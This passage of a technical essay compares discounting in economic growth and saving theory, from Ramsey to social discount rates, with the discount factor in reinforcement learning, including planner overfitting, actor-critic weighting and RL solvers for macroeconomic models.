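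His original version also had a technical flaw, because it required the person to rank every possible program. That is impossible if utility has no upper limit, since consumption could then grow fast enough to make the discounted sum infinite. The axioms thus ruled out common utility functions such as the logarithm. Bleichrodt and colleagues solve this by restricting the ranking to programs whose discounted utility is finite.

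### Ramsey's case against discounting

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save. He assumed that the nation lasts forever and gives equal weight to enjoyment at every date. He wrote that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination".

An endless undiscounted total can be infinite, so Ramsey measured how far each year falls short of the highest attainable level of enjoyment, which he called bliss. If the nation approaches bliss quickly enough, the total shortfall is finite and a planner can minimise it. The solution is a simple rule:

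saving × marginal utility of consumption = bliss − current enjoyment

John Maynard Keynes gave Ramsey an intuitive argument for the rule. If a nation that saves z pounds a year saves one pound less, it delays every later stage by 1/z of a year. It therefore loses 1/z of the gap between bliss and current enjoyment, and when saving is optimal, this loss equals the enjoyment gained by spending the pound. In Ramsey's illustration, a family with £500 a year should spend about £200 and save £300. Its enjoyment is then 3 units, bliss is 8, and an extra pound is worth about 1/60 of a unit, so the rule gives 5 ÷ (1/60) = 300. Ramsey acknowledged that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

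He also worked out the case with discounting and saw why the rate should be constant. If people discounted the first fifty years at a higher rate than later years, they would compare enjoyment in 2000 with enjoyment in 2050 at the lower rate. People alive in 2000 would make the same comparison at the higher rate, so the two generations would disagree about the plan.

Ramsey may have treated private and public choices differently. In an earlier talk to a private Cambridge society, he had discounted the distant future himself. The economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023), is that the talk expressed Ramsey's personal discount rate while the paper concerned the rate for society.

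One reply to Ramsey is that equal treatment conflicts with other reasonable principles. Peter Diamond published this result in 1965 and credited it to Menahem Yaari. Suppose one generation in an endless line receives a benefit of 1 and the others receive 0. Under equal treatment, the stream is equally good whichever generation receives the benefit. As the benefit moves further into the future, the stream matches (0, 0, 0, …) for more and more generations. If value is continuous, meaning that streams that match for more and more generations approach the same value, then a benefit to the first generation must be worth nothing. This contradicts monotonicity, the principle that a stream is better if someone gains and nobody loses.

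This form of continuity assumes that a benefit loses importance as it moves far enough into the future, which is close to what Ramsey denied, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) treats continuity as hard to reject. In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved, without assuming continuity, that no function can assign a number to every endless stream while satisfying both monotonicity and equal treatment, so a planner who accepts both principles must do without a numerical score.

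### A cake and a growing economy

Another reply is that a planner who does not discount the future may have no best plan. Two small examples with logarithmic utility show that whether one exists depends on the economy.

In the first, a household has a cake of size K that neither grows nor spoils, and it eats an amount c_t in period t. It maximises Σ β^t log c_t. A small extra bite in period t is worth β^t/c_t. This must be the same in every period, since otherwise the household could gain by moving a bite from one period to another. Each period's consumption is therefore β times the previous one, and the total is c_0/(1−β). Setting the total equal to K gives

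c_0 = (1−β)K

| β | Share of the cake eaten in the first period | Periods until half or less remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 7 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 693 |
| approaching 1 | approaches 0 | grows without limit |
| 1 | no optimal plan | |

At β = 0, the household eats the whole cake at once. As β approaches 1, the amount it eats in any given period approaches zero. Each plan with β below 1 still uses up the whole cake over time, but the plans approach eating nothing, which is the worst plan.

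At β = 1, no optimal plan exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes this example to David Gale. Evening out two unequal portions improves any plan that has them. For a cake of size 1, changing the first two portions from 0.5 and 0.25 to 0.375 each raises total utility by about 0.118. The only plan with equal portions forever is to eat nothing. If the household had only T periods, it would eat K/T in each, so the difficulty again comes from the infinite horizon.

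In the second example, the household is a small economy. With capital k_t it produces output y_t = A k_t^α, where α, the capital share, is between 0 and 1. It eats part of the output and saves the rest as the next period's capital, and all capital wears out after one period. Suppose it saves a share s. Capital that is 1% higher raises output by about α% in the next period, α²% in the one after that, and so on. The discounted effects add up to αβ/(1−αβ), so the household chooses s to maximise

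log(1−s) + [αβ/(1−αβ)] log s

and the solution is s = αβ.

With α = ⅓, the saving rate is 0 at β = 0, 16.7% at 0.5, and 32% at 0.96. As β approaches 1, it approaches α, or 33.3%. This is the golden-rule rate, which gives the highest consumption the economy can sustain. With A = 1, long-run consumption is 0.340 per period at β = 0.5 and 0.385 at the golden rule. (A period in which all capital wears out is more like 25 years than one. An annual β of 0.96 is about 0.36 over 25 years, which implies a saving rate of 12%.)

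The limiting plan is sensible here because the effects of each unit of saving fade even without discounting. At β = 1 they add up to α/(1−α), which is finite. In the cake problem, by contrast, a bite that the household saves today remains available forever.

### Comparing plans by their running totals

The total utility of the golden-rule plan is still infinite, so we need another definition of optimality. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed the overtaking criterion in 1965, and Gale used a similar approach in 1967. Under von Weizsäcker's criterion, one plan is at least as good as another if, from some date on, its running total of undiscounted utility is at least as high. A plan is optimal if it is at least as good as every other feasible plan.

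In the economy with α = ⅓ and a starting output of 1, saving a third of output gives less consumption than saving 20% in the first two periods and more in every later one. Its running total of utility is behind by 0.182 after one period and by 0.194 after two, but it moves ahead in the sixth period and stays ahead. The running total from saving a third eventually stays ahead of that from any other plan, so saving a third is optimal.

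The overtaking criterion doesn't identify a best plan for eating the cake. If a household evens out two unequal portions, its running total of utility stays ahead of the old plan's from then on, so for every plan there is a better one. Overtaking satisfies both equal treatment and monotonicity, but it can't rank every pair of plans, such as two whose running totals keep overtaking each other.

Discounting doesn't guarantee an optimum if the discount factor can change over time. In 1979, Mitra studied when optimal plans exist in growth models with variable discount rates. In the cake example, if utility in period t has weight w_t, the household should eat in proportion to these weights, which is possible only if their sum is finite. With weights of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, every period's discount factor is below 1 and the factors approach 1, but the sum is infinite, so no optimum exists. With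 weights of 1, ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the factors also approach 1, but the sum is finite and the household eats about 61% of the cake in the first period.

Koopmans, in *On the Concept of Optimal Economic Growth* (1965), examined Ramsey's position in this way. He ran what he called "logical experiments", in which he applied different discount rates to a simple growing economy. Koopmans found that zero was the lowest rate for which an optimal path exists. The log growth model shows what goes wrong below it. At β = 1.2, the formula gives a saving rate of 40%, which keeps capital above the golden-rule level. As *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality* explains, such a path is inefficient, because another path gives at least as much consumption at every date and more at some. (Factors above 1 can still be consistent with an optimum when consumption grows, as an earlier section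 showed.)

A zero discount rate worked only because Koopmans compared welfare per person, and he called this a "close escape for virtue". If the planner counts every person and the population grows by 1% a year, each year's weight is 1.01β times the previous year's. This ratio must not exceed 1, so β can be at most about 0.990.

Even if an undiscounted optimum exists, it may demand a lot from the present generation. The Stanford Encyclopedia considers an economy in which capital earns a constant 5% a year. The best saving rate is then (r−ρ)/(σr), where σ, as before, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. It applies this formula to the parameters of three economists who worked on climate change:

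| Economist | ρ | σ | Best saving rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Cline (1992) | 0 | 1.5 | 67% |
| William Nordhaus (1994) | 3% | 1 | 40% |
| Nicholas Stern (2007) | 0.1% | 1 | 98% |

The encyclopedia calls the last figure outlandish, and agrees with Koopmans that a planner should check the consequences of a discount rate before adopting it. But the low discount rate only partly explains the figure. With σ = 2, Stern's ρ gives a saving rate of 49%. In the growth model above, where returns to capital diminish, a planner who doesn't discount and has σ = 1 saves only a third.

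The same test can also count against discounting. In a 1974 model by Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal, production requires an exhaustible resource, and a planner who discounts lets consumption fall towards zero in the long run. Robert Solow showed the same year that consumption can rise indefinitely if the planner doesn't discount.

### The Euler equation and the interest rate

For a household that can save at an interest rate r, β determines how consumption changes over time. Saving one more unit today costs u′(c_t), where u′ is marginal utility, and provides 1 + r units in the next period. If the household has chosen well, the cost and the benefit are equal:

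u′(c_t) = β(1+r) u′(c_{t+1})

This is the Euler equation. If β(1+r) is above 1, marginal utility falls over time, so consumption rises. If it is below 1, consumption falls. Consumption is constant only when β(1+r) = 1, which gives the steady-state interest rate

r = 1/β − 1

A β of 0.96 implies a rate of about 4.2% a year. The rate is zero at β = 1. It grows without limit as β approaches 0, because a household that gives the future no weight will not save at any return.

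Ramsey had already found that the interest rate equals the discount rate in equilibrium if everyone discounts at the same rate. He also considered families with different rates. Those with a discount rate below the interest rate keep increasing their consumption until they reach bliss, while those with a higher rate cut theirs until they can barely survive. A small difference in patience that persists long enough can therefore produce an extreme difference in wealth.

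The Euler equation compares only neighbouring periods, so it can't detect a household that saves too much forever. Suppose β is 0.9 and the cake has a size of 1. The best plan starts with a portion of 0.1. A plan that starts with 0.05 and shrinks each portion by 10% also satisfies the Euler equation, but it leaves half the cake uneaten. The transversality condition excludes it:

β^t u′(c_t) k_{t+1} → 0 as t → ∞

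Here k_{t+1} is the cake left after period t, so the condition requires its discounted value to approach 0. Under the wasteful plan, β^t u′(c_t) is always 1/0.05 = 20 and the remaining cake approaches 0.5, so the product approaches 10. Under the best plan, the product approaches 0.

The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a weaker condition, that this value approaches some finite number. This condition isn't enough in general, because the wasteful plan satisfies it, but it is useful at β = 1. On the golden-rule path with α = ⅓, the value of capital stays at ½ in every period, so the usual condition fails even though the path is optimal by the overtaking criterion.

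The two conditions also explain why the undiscounted cake-eating problem has no solution. At β = 1, the Euler equation requires equal portions in every period. If the portions are positive, the cake eventually runs out, and if they are zero, none of it is ever eaten.

### How β gets its number

Macroeconomists often calibrate β, which means choosing the value that makes a model match some long-run average. In a growth model where only a fraction d of capital wears out each year, the steady-state condition is

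1/β − 1 = α(y/k) − d

If α is ⅓, capital is 2.75 times annual output, and d is 8%, the right-hand side is 4.1% and β is about 0.96. If capital is three times output, β is about 0.97. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott used 0.99 per quarter in their influential 1982 model of business cycles.

This method relies on the rest of the model, because the β that fits a given interest rate and growth rate depends on σ. It also assumes the economy is near its steady state. Ramsey warned that reaching equilibrium could take centuries, and the interest rate could be far above the discount rate in the meantime.

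Other economists estimate β from data on consumption. Lars Hansen and Kenneth Singleton introduced a widely used method in 1982. With the utility function from the discussion of growing rewards, the Euler equation implies that

β(1+r)(c_{t+1}/c_t)^(−σ)

should equal 1 on average. They looked for the β and σ that come closest to satisfying this and related conditions. In 2002, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas and Jonathan Parker instead compared a model of saving over a working life with the average consumption of American households at each age, and estimated a β of about 0.96.

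Researchers estimate discount rates from experiments and surveys in which people choose between earlier and later rewards. Frederick and colleagues found "spectacular variation" in these estimates, both between and within studies. Part of the variation comes from how researchers ask the questions. But people may also prefer an earlier reward because the later one is uncertain, or because their tastes may change. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any such reason and "time preference" only for preferring utility sooner for its own sake. They doubt that a single discount rate can represent all these reasons, because the reasons differ from one choice to another.

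### What choices can reveal

A deeper problem is that different discount factors can explain the same choices. Suppose someone is indifferent between 90 now and 100 in a year. This fits a β of 0.9 if utility equals the amount of money, x, and a β of 0.81 if utility is x², since 0.81 × 100² = 90². Raising β^t u(x) to any positive power changes the discount factor but not the ranking of single dated payments. Fievet notes that Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein established this in 1982. Choices between streams of several payments are more informative about the discount factor, because squaring each discounted utility would generally change the ranking of their sums.

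The same difficulty affects models of repeated decisions, such as when to replace an engine. John Rust showed in 1994 that data on such decisions can't identify β without further assumptions. This follows from the same algebra that Ngo used to turn approval into an ordinary reward. Let Q be the action values under the true β. For any other factor β′, there is a new reward that gives a decision maker with that factor the same Q, and so the same choices. At β′ = 0 the new reward is Q itself, so the choices of a very patient person could also be those of a myopic person with different tastes. In his 1987 study of bus engines, Rust set β to 0.9999 per month instead of estimating it.

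Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 which extra assumptions would be enough to identify β. Economists usually assume that random shocks with a known distribution affect each payoff, which lets them infer the differences in value between actions from how often people choose each one. Even then, β remains unknown unless the economist restricts the payoffs. One approach is to find something that affects future payoffs but not present ones. Suppose a worker is deciding whether to take a course, and learns that it will raise next year's wage by 2 more than expected. The value of taking the course rises by 2β, while cutting its price by 1 raises that value by 1. The economist can infer β by comparing the worker's responses to the two changes.

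In 2020, Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord proved that such a restriction narrows β down to a finite set of values, but not always to one. For example, suppose a change leaves an action's payoff today the same, raises next year's by 1, and lowers the following year's by 1. The value of the action then changes by β − β². If the economist observes a difference of 0.09, β could be either 0.1 or 0.9, and a person with the first value is far less patient than a person with the second. Later work by Abbring, Daljord and Fedor Iskhakov extends the analysis to present bias, where the economist has to identify two discounting parameters instead of one.

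An estimate of β therefore depends on assumptions about payoffs, including their functional form, that the observed choices can't fully test. In 2018, Tatiana Komarova and colleagues showed that β can often be identified if payoffs are linear in the unknown parameters, but the estimate is then only as reliable as the linearity assumption.

### Social discount rates

People who aren't yet born make no choices that could reveal how much weight they should get. Some economists would base the weight on how today's savers balance present and future, a view that Koopmans associated with Peter Bauer. Others follow Ramsey and treat it as an ethical question. The dispute matters most for long-lived problems such as climate change. With Stern's ρ of 0.1% a year, which he based on the risk of human extinction, utility a century from now has about 90% of the weight of utility today. With Nordhaus's 3%,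 it has about 5%. Governments normally quote a discount rate for consumption, roughly ρ + σg, which also depends on the growth rate g. As of 2025, the UK Treasury used 3.5% for the first 30 years, made up of 0.5 points for time preference, 1 point for the risk of catastrophe and similar events, and 2 points for growth, with lower rates for later years. The United States lowered its main rate to 2% in 2023, but in 2025 it returned to its 2003 guidance, which uses 3% and 7%. A 2018 study by Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed about 200 experts. Their median answer was 2% for the social discount rate and 0.5% for pure time preference, though the most common answer for the latter was zero.

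## Part of the problem or a setting of the algorithm

In economics, β describes a household's preferences, whereas reinforcement learning researchers often tune γ to get the best score. Petrik and Scherrer write in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor* (2008) that the discount factor came from economic models but often has no meaning in a reinforcement learning problem. They say people use it there to keep total rewards bounded and make the Bellman operator a contraction. This contrast between the fields is mostly right, but both have important exceptions.

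### Training with one discount factor and scoring with another

Researchers commonly train an agent with a γ below 1 but report the undiscounted sum of rewards, such as the points the agent earns in a game. In these cases γ is a setting of the algorithm, because if it were part of the problem, researchers would also use it to score the finished policy.

Petrik and Scherrer tested discount factors below 1 in Tetris, where the natural discount factor γ is 1 because a completed line counts the same whenever the player removes it. They trained a player with approximate value iteration, which estimates values from a few features of the board instead of storing one for every position. The player removed about 4,000 lines per game with γ = 1 and more than 20,000 with γ between 0.84 and 0.88, although those values give an effective horizon of only six to eight moves.

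Write γ_eval for the discount factor that defines the score and γ for the one the planner uses. Lowering γ below γ_eval makes the planner optimise the wrong objective, which changes the optimal values by at most

(γ_eval − γ) r_max / [(1−γ)(1−γ_eval)]

where r_max is the largest reward. But it also reduces the damage from inaccurate value estimates. Under Petrik and Scherrer's assumptions, this damage is at most

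2γε r_max / (1−γ)³

where ε measures how poorly the features fit the values. With γ_eval = 0.9, r_max = 10 and ε = 0.01, the two bounds add up to 180 at γ = 0.9 and to about 69 at γ = 0.77, where the sum is smallest. However, rewards between 0 and 10 can't produce a discounted loss above 100 in this case, so a bound of 180 says nothing. Petrik and Scherrer acknowledge that such loose bounds can't fully explain the improvement.

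They suggest that the timing of rewards in Tetris also matters. Clearing a line takes 2.5 pieces on average, so rewards arrive only on some moves, while estimation errors occur on every move. A lower γ should therefore remove more error than reward. Yet if the true discount factor is 0.99, their calculation predicts an improvement only when the error ε is at least 0.4, close to the 0.5 obtained by giving every board the same value. The gain, averaged over ten training runs, was very large, and the theory accounts for only part of it.

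### Planning from limited data

A lower γ can also help a planner that must estimate the transition probabilities. Suppose a robot can stay where it is for a reward of 1 per step, or leave for good. If it leaves, it gets no immediate reward and moves with probability 0.1 to a room that gives 3 per step, and otherwise to a room that gives nothing. Staying is better at every discount factor.

Suppose the robot's data contain two departures, one of which reached the good room. The estimated probability is then 0.5, so leaving seems to be worth 1.5γ/(1−γ), compared with 1/(1−γ) for staying. A planner with γ = 0.99 leaves, giving up a return of 100 for a true expected return of 29.7, while a planner with γ = 0.5 stays. But if the true probability were 0.5, the short-sighted planner would still stay, even though leaving would have the higher expected return under γ_eval = 0.99.

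*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains this as overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in the data. The paper fixes the rewards and counts the policies that would be optimal under at least one set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0, there is only one such policy if no state has tied rewards. Raising γ never removes a policy from the set. Near γ = 1, the set typically contains at least A^(S−2) policies, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A low γ therefore leaves the planner fewer policies with which to fit chance patterns.

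The set can't shrink as γ rises because adding pauses to a process can offset the increase. If the process stays in its current state with probability 10/11 (about 0.909) on each step, planning with γ = 0.99 ranks policies exactly as planning with γ = 0.9 does without the pauses.

Jiang and colleagues bound the planner's loss by the sum of two terms, one that falls to zero as γ rises to γ_eval and another that grows with γ but shrinks as the data increase. The best γ should therefore be higher when there are more data. Their experiments on random problems with 10 states and γ_eval = 0.99 confirmed this. As γ rose, the policies kept improving on the estimated model, but on the true model they first improved and then got worse. With more data, they started to get worse at a higher γ.

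Later work found the same pattern in other settings. In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018), adding random actions or restricting the planner to simpler policies had a similar effect to lowering γ. *POMRL* (2022) found that the best γ is higher when the learner has accurate prior knowledge about the transitions, as it is when the learner has more data. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that a lower γ reduced errors in value estimates for learners that can't collect new data, especially when the approximation was poor.

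Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for several bootstrapping methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding an explicit penalty to the quantity the method minimises. The error that drives a single update suggests why:

R + γV(s′) − V(s) = [R + γ_eval V(s′) − V(s)] − (γ_eval − γ)V(s′)

The last term limits estimates that are based on a high value for the next state. Amit and colleagues found that the term's usefulness depends on the amount and distribution of the data and on how quickly the process mixes.

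A lower γ is also equivalent to a less certain model of the world. Suppose a planner keeps γ_eval but assumes that each step has a 1 − γ/γ_eval chance of ending in a completely random state. These jumps add the same amount to the value of every action, so the planner makes the same choices as one that uses γ. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 corresponds to a 9% chance of a jump. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this kind of equivalence to compare remedies for scarce data. A lower γ is a poor remedy when the data are uneven, because the same 9% applies to an action with a thousand observations and an action with two.

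### The missing weight in actor-critic methods

In these planning methods, a lower γ at least defines a clear objective. This isn't always true of actor-critic methods, which train a policy (the actor) with the help of a second model that estimates values (the critic). The gradient of the expected discounted return is

∇J_γ = E[ Σ γ^t ∇log π(A_t | S_t) Q_γ(S_t, A_t) ], for t = 0, 1, 2, …

The discount factor appears twice in the policy gradient. Inside Q_γ, it discounts the rewards that follow an action. The outer factor γ^t discounts the action's whole contribution according to how late in the episode it comes. Most implementations discount inside Q_γ but omit the outer factor. With γ = 0.99, that factor is about 0.007 at step 500, so an agent that used it would learn almost nothing from the later part of a long episode.

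At γ = 0, the outer weight is 1 on the first step and 0 on every later step, so the exact gradient would train only the first action of each episode. Training myopically in every state, as MONA does, therefore requires leaving this weight out. At γ = 1, the weight is always 1, so leaving it out changes nothing.

Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, examined eight algorithms in a popular software library, including PPO. All eight omitted the weight, but only one of the accompanying papers pointed this out. Nota and Thomas then asked whether the resulting update is the gradient of some other objective.

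They answer with an example of two decisions. The agent continues at the first decision with probability p, and otherwise the episode ends with no reward. If it continues, it earns a reward of 1 at the second decision with probability q, and otherwise nothing. Separate parameters θ₁ and θ₂ control p and q. Writing p′ and q′ for the derivatives, the update without the outer weight has the components

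F₁ = γp′q and F₂ = pq′

If F₁ and F₂ were the partial derivatives of a smooth objective, the derivative of F₁ with respect to θ₂ would equal the derivative of F₂ with respect to θ₁. The first is γp′q′ and the second is p′q′, so they are equal only when γ = 1. For any lower γ, no smooth objective has this update as its gradient.

The update in this example still raises both p and q, so it does no harm. It can do harm when one parameter controls several decisions. In another of Nota and Thomas's examples, the agent has the same probability of choosing action 1 in every state, and γ is 0. On the first step, action 1 earns 1 and action 2 earns −1. On the second step, action 1 earns −2 but leads to a reward of 100, while action 2 earns 2 but leads to −100. Always choosing action 1 is best both for the first reward and for the total. But the update gives both steps full weight and counts only their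 immediate rewards. Action 2's advantage of 4 on the second step is twice action 1's advantage of 2 on the first, so the agent learns to choose action 2 every time, for a total of −99 instead of 99.

*A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2020) defends the usual practice in two ways. If the real objective is undiscounted, the outer weight should be 1, and the discounting inside Q_γ is a deliberate simplification that makes learning easier. If the objective is discounted, training on later states can still help the network form useful representations. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), summarizing this work in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, report that restoring the weight in PPO worsened performance on some tasks.

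Wang and colleagues also prove that the update without the outer weight reaches the best discounted return when every state has its own parameters and can be a starting state, given some conditions on how the process moves between states. This is consistent with Nota and Thomas's example. When each state has its own parameters, the weight on a state affects only how fast the policy improves there, so leaving it out can make learning faster or slower. If states share parameters, the weights also determine which states take priority when a change improves the policy in some states and worsens it in others. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover neural networks, which share parameters across states. For more general policies, Wang and colleagues show that the difference between the normalised directions of the two updates shrinks at least in proportion to 1−γ as γ approaches 1.

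Nota and Thomas's theorem covers the average update on data from the current policy, but not methods that reuse old data or add other terms to the objective. They acknowledge that methods without the discount weight work well in practice, for reasons that remain unclear.

### When γ can't change the ranking

As Dewanto and Gallagher showed, γ can't change the ranking of policies if we average each policy's value over the states it visits in the long run. The proof is short. Let d be the row of shares of time that a policy spends in each state in the long run. One more step under the policy leaves these shares unchanged, so dP = d, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities. Taking the average of both sides of V = r + γPV with these shares as weights gives

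dV = dr + γdPV = g + γdV

because dr is the average reward, g. Hence

dV = g/(1−γ)

so this measure ranks policies by their average reward. Naik, Shariff and colleagues use this identity in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) to argue that average reward is the right objective for continuing tasks.

The identity requires a task that never ends, a policy that doesn't change over time, and long-run shares of time in each state that don't depend on the starting state. The discount factor must be below 1 and the same in every state. Most importantly, each policy's value must be an average over the states that policy visits.

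γ matters again if we compare policies from a fixed state. For the robot with two loops, at γ = 0.5, the short loop is worth 0.32 at the base and the long loop 0.04. Averaged over the states along each loop, the short loop is worth 2 and the long one 4. The long loop's average is higher than its value at the base because it includes states just before the reward of 20, which is discounted over nine steps from the base.

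Q-learning compares actions in each state separately, so its choices depend on γ. Naik and colleagues show this with a choice between two loops. With a low γ, the agent prefers an immediate reward of 1 to a reward of 2 on the fifth step.

The title of Naik and colleagues' paper refers to a further problem. The usual definition calls a policy optimal if it has the highest value in every state. Such a policy always exists, but a neural network may be unable to represent it. Among the policies the network can represent, one may be better in some states and another in others, so a designer has to decide how much each state counts. Weighting states by the share of time the agent spends in them in the long run leads to average reward. Naik and colleagues reject weighting by the starting state, because an agent in a continuing task may never return there.

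That is a judgement about what matters in the task, since the discounted return from a given start is a well-defined objective and the one economists normally use. In the earlier growth model, saving a third of output gives the highest long-run utility, but a household with β = 0.5 saves half as much, because it also counts the consumption it would give up while building the capital.

### Discounting as part of the preferences

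The opposing view is that γ helps to define what the agent should do. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) treats the reward function and the discount factor as a pair that determines which behaviour is preferable. On this view, a designer who changes γ to speed up learning may also change the task.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asks whether a fixed γ can express every reasonable set of preferences. In one example, a walker travels forever along a cliff that has three paths. The high path is worth 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. The walker can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up.

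Suppose that on the middle path, jumping now is worth 80 and waiting one step first is worth 70. With a fixed γ, the reward for that step must be 70 − 80γ, so staying forever is worth (70 − 80γ)/(1−γ). If the corresponding values on the high path are 70 and 60, staying there forever is worth (60 − 70γ)/(1−γ). Staying on the middle path is therefore always worth 10 more than staying on the high path, although the designer valued it at 50 less. Separate discount factors solve the problem, with 0.875 for a step on the middle path and 0.5 for a step on the high path.

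Pitis derives this more general form from seven axioms. One of them, dynamic consistency, is much like Koopmans's stationarity and requires today's ranking of plans for tomorrow to match the ranking made tomorrow. The resulting discount factor can depend on the state and action, and can exceed 1 as long as rewards are still discounted in the long run. This long-run requirement resembles the condition of eventual discounting in economics.

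Pitis also shows that a problem with a fixed γ below 1 can reproduce the value of the best policy. In the cliff example, jumping down can correctly come out as the best action even if the value of staying is wrong. That error matters for a system that learns from people's comparisons of imperfect behaviour, but not for an agent that only needs the best policy.

Later axiomatic work also allows discounting to vary. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), discounting can depend on the transition between states, and the preferences determine which objective applies. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) considers agents that serve several objectives with different discount factors. If two people have factors of 0.5 and 0.9 and count equally, their average weights on successive rewards are 1, 0.7, 0.53 and 0.427. The ratio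 of each weight to the previous one rises, so a plan that looks best today may not look best tomorrow. To stay consistent, the agent must account for how much time has passed, and its reward can no longer depend on the current state and action alone.

The axioms determine what form discounting can take, but they don't tell a designer what value of γ to use. They also don't imply that the γ in a training program expresses a preference. Someone who wants a Tetris player to remove as many lines as possible has a γ_eval of 1, even if training works best with a γ of 0.86. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from using one symbol for both the designer's preference and the planner's horizon.

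### Solving economic models with reinforcement learning

Economists also tune β when they calibrate a model, but they look for the value that makes the model's households behave like real ones, not the value that makes them best off. The calibrated β may reflect the risk of death as well as impatience, because that risk works like the random stopping described earlier. Suppose a person discounts by 0.98 a year for impatience, has a 1% annual risk of death and cares about nothing after death. That person acts like someone with no risk of death and a β of 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.970. If people began to live longer, such a β would have to change even if their tastes stayed the same.

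Once an economist has chosen β, an algorithm that solves the model has to use it. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) writes the objective of reinforcement learning with β in place of γ. Lowering β to make learning easier would solve a different model. In a simple model without long-run growth, replacing 0.96 with 0.90 would raise the steady-state interest rate from 4.2% to 11.1%, and an economist might mistake the difference for a finding about the economy. A solver could still start with a lower factor if it ended with β. But when the economist is studying a learning algorithm itself, such as a seller's pricing software, γ describes the software.

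*Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps each model's own discount factor, β. It solves three models in which households with different incomes and wealth decide how much to save. Households lend to one another in the Huggett model and own productive capital in the Krusell–Smith model. The third, a "HANK" model, adds prices that are costly for firms to change.

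The algorithm simulates many possible histories of the economy, adds up the discounted utilities, and adjusts the households' decision rules to increase the total. It can't simulate forever, so it ends each history at the first period T for which β^T is below a chosen tolerance.

| Model | β | Tolerance for β^T | Periods simulated | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huggett | 0.96 | 0.001 | 170 | 75 seconds |
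| Krusell–Smith | 0.95 | 0.01 | 90 | 57 seconds |
| HANK | 0.975 | 0.01 | 182 | 200 seconds |

(The paper's main text gives a β of 0.95 for the HANK model, but its appendix gives 0.975, which matches the 182 periods.) If utility were the same in every period, the omitted periods would make up about 0.1% of the discounted total in the Huggett model and 1% in the others. Stopping early therefore changes the objective slightly, but far less than lowering β would.

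High discount factors usually make returns noisy. Yang and colleagues reduce this noise by simulating only prices and shocks to the whole economy. Households in the model know their budgets and the probabilities of changes in their own income, so the algorithm calculates exactly how saving affects their future wealth.

A check of the method replaced the market interest rate in the Huggett model with a given random process, so that ordinary value iteration could solve the household's problem. The two methods produced almost identical consumption rules. This supports the algorithm's treatment of β, although the full models also assume that households base decisions on current prices rather than the whole distribution of wealth.

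A single model may need more than one discount factor. In the HANK model, households discount utility by β, while firms discount profits at the market interest rate, which changes over time. An algorithm that used one γ for both would misrepresent the firms.

Simulating until β^T is negligible is practical here because each period is a year. β^T would take 688 periods to fall below 0.001 with a quarterly β of 0.99, and about 69,000 with the monthly β of 0.9999 in Rust's study of bus engines.
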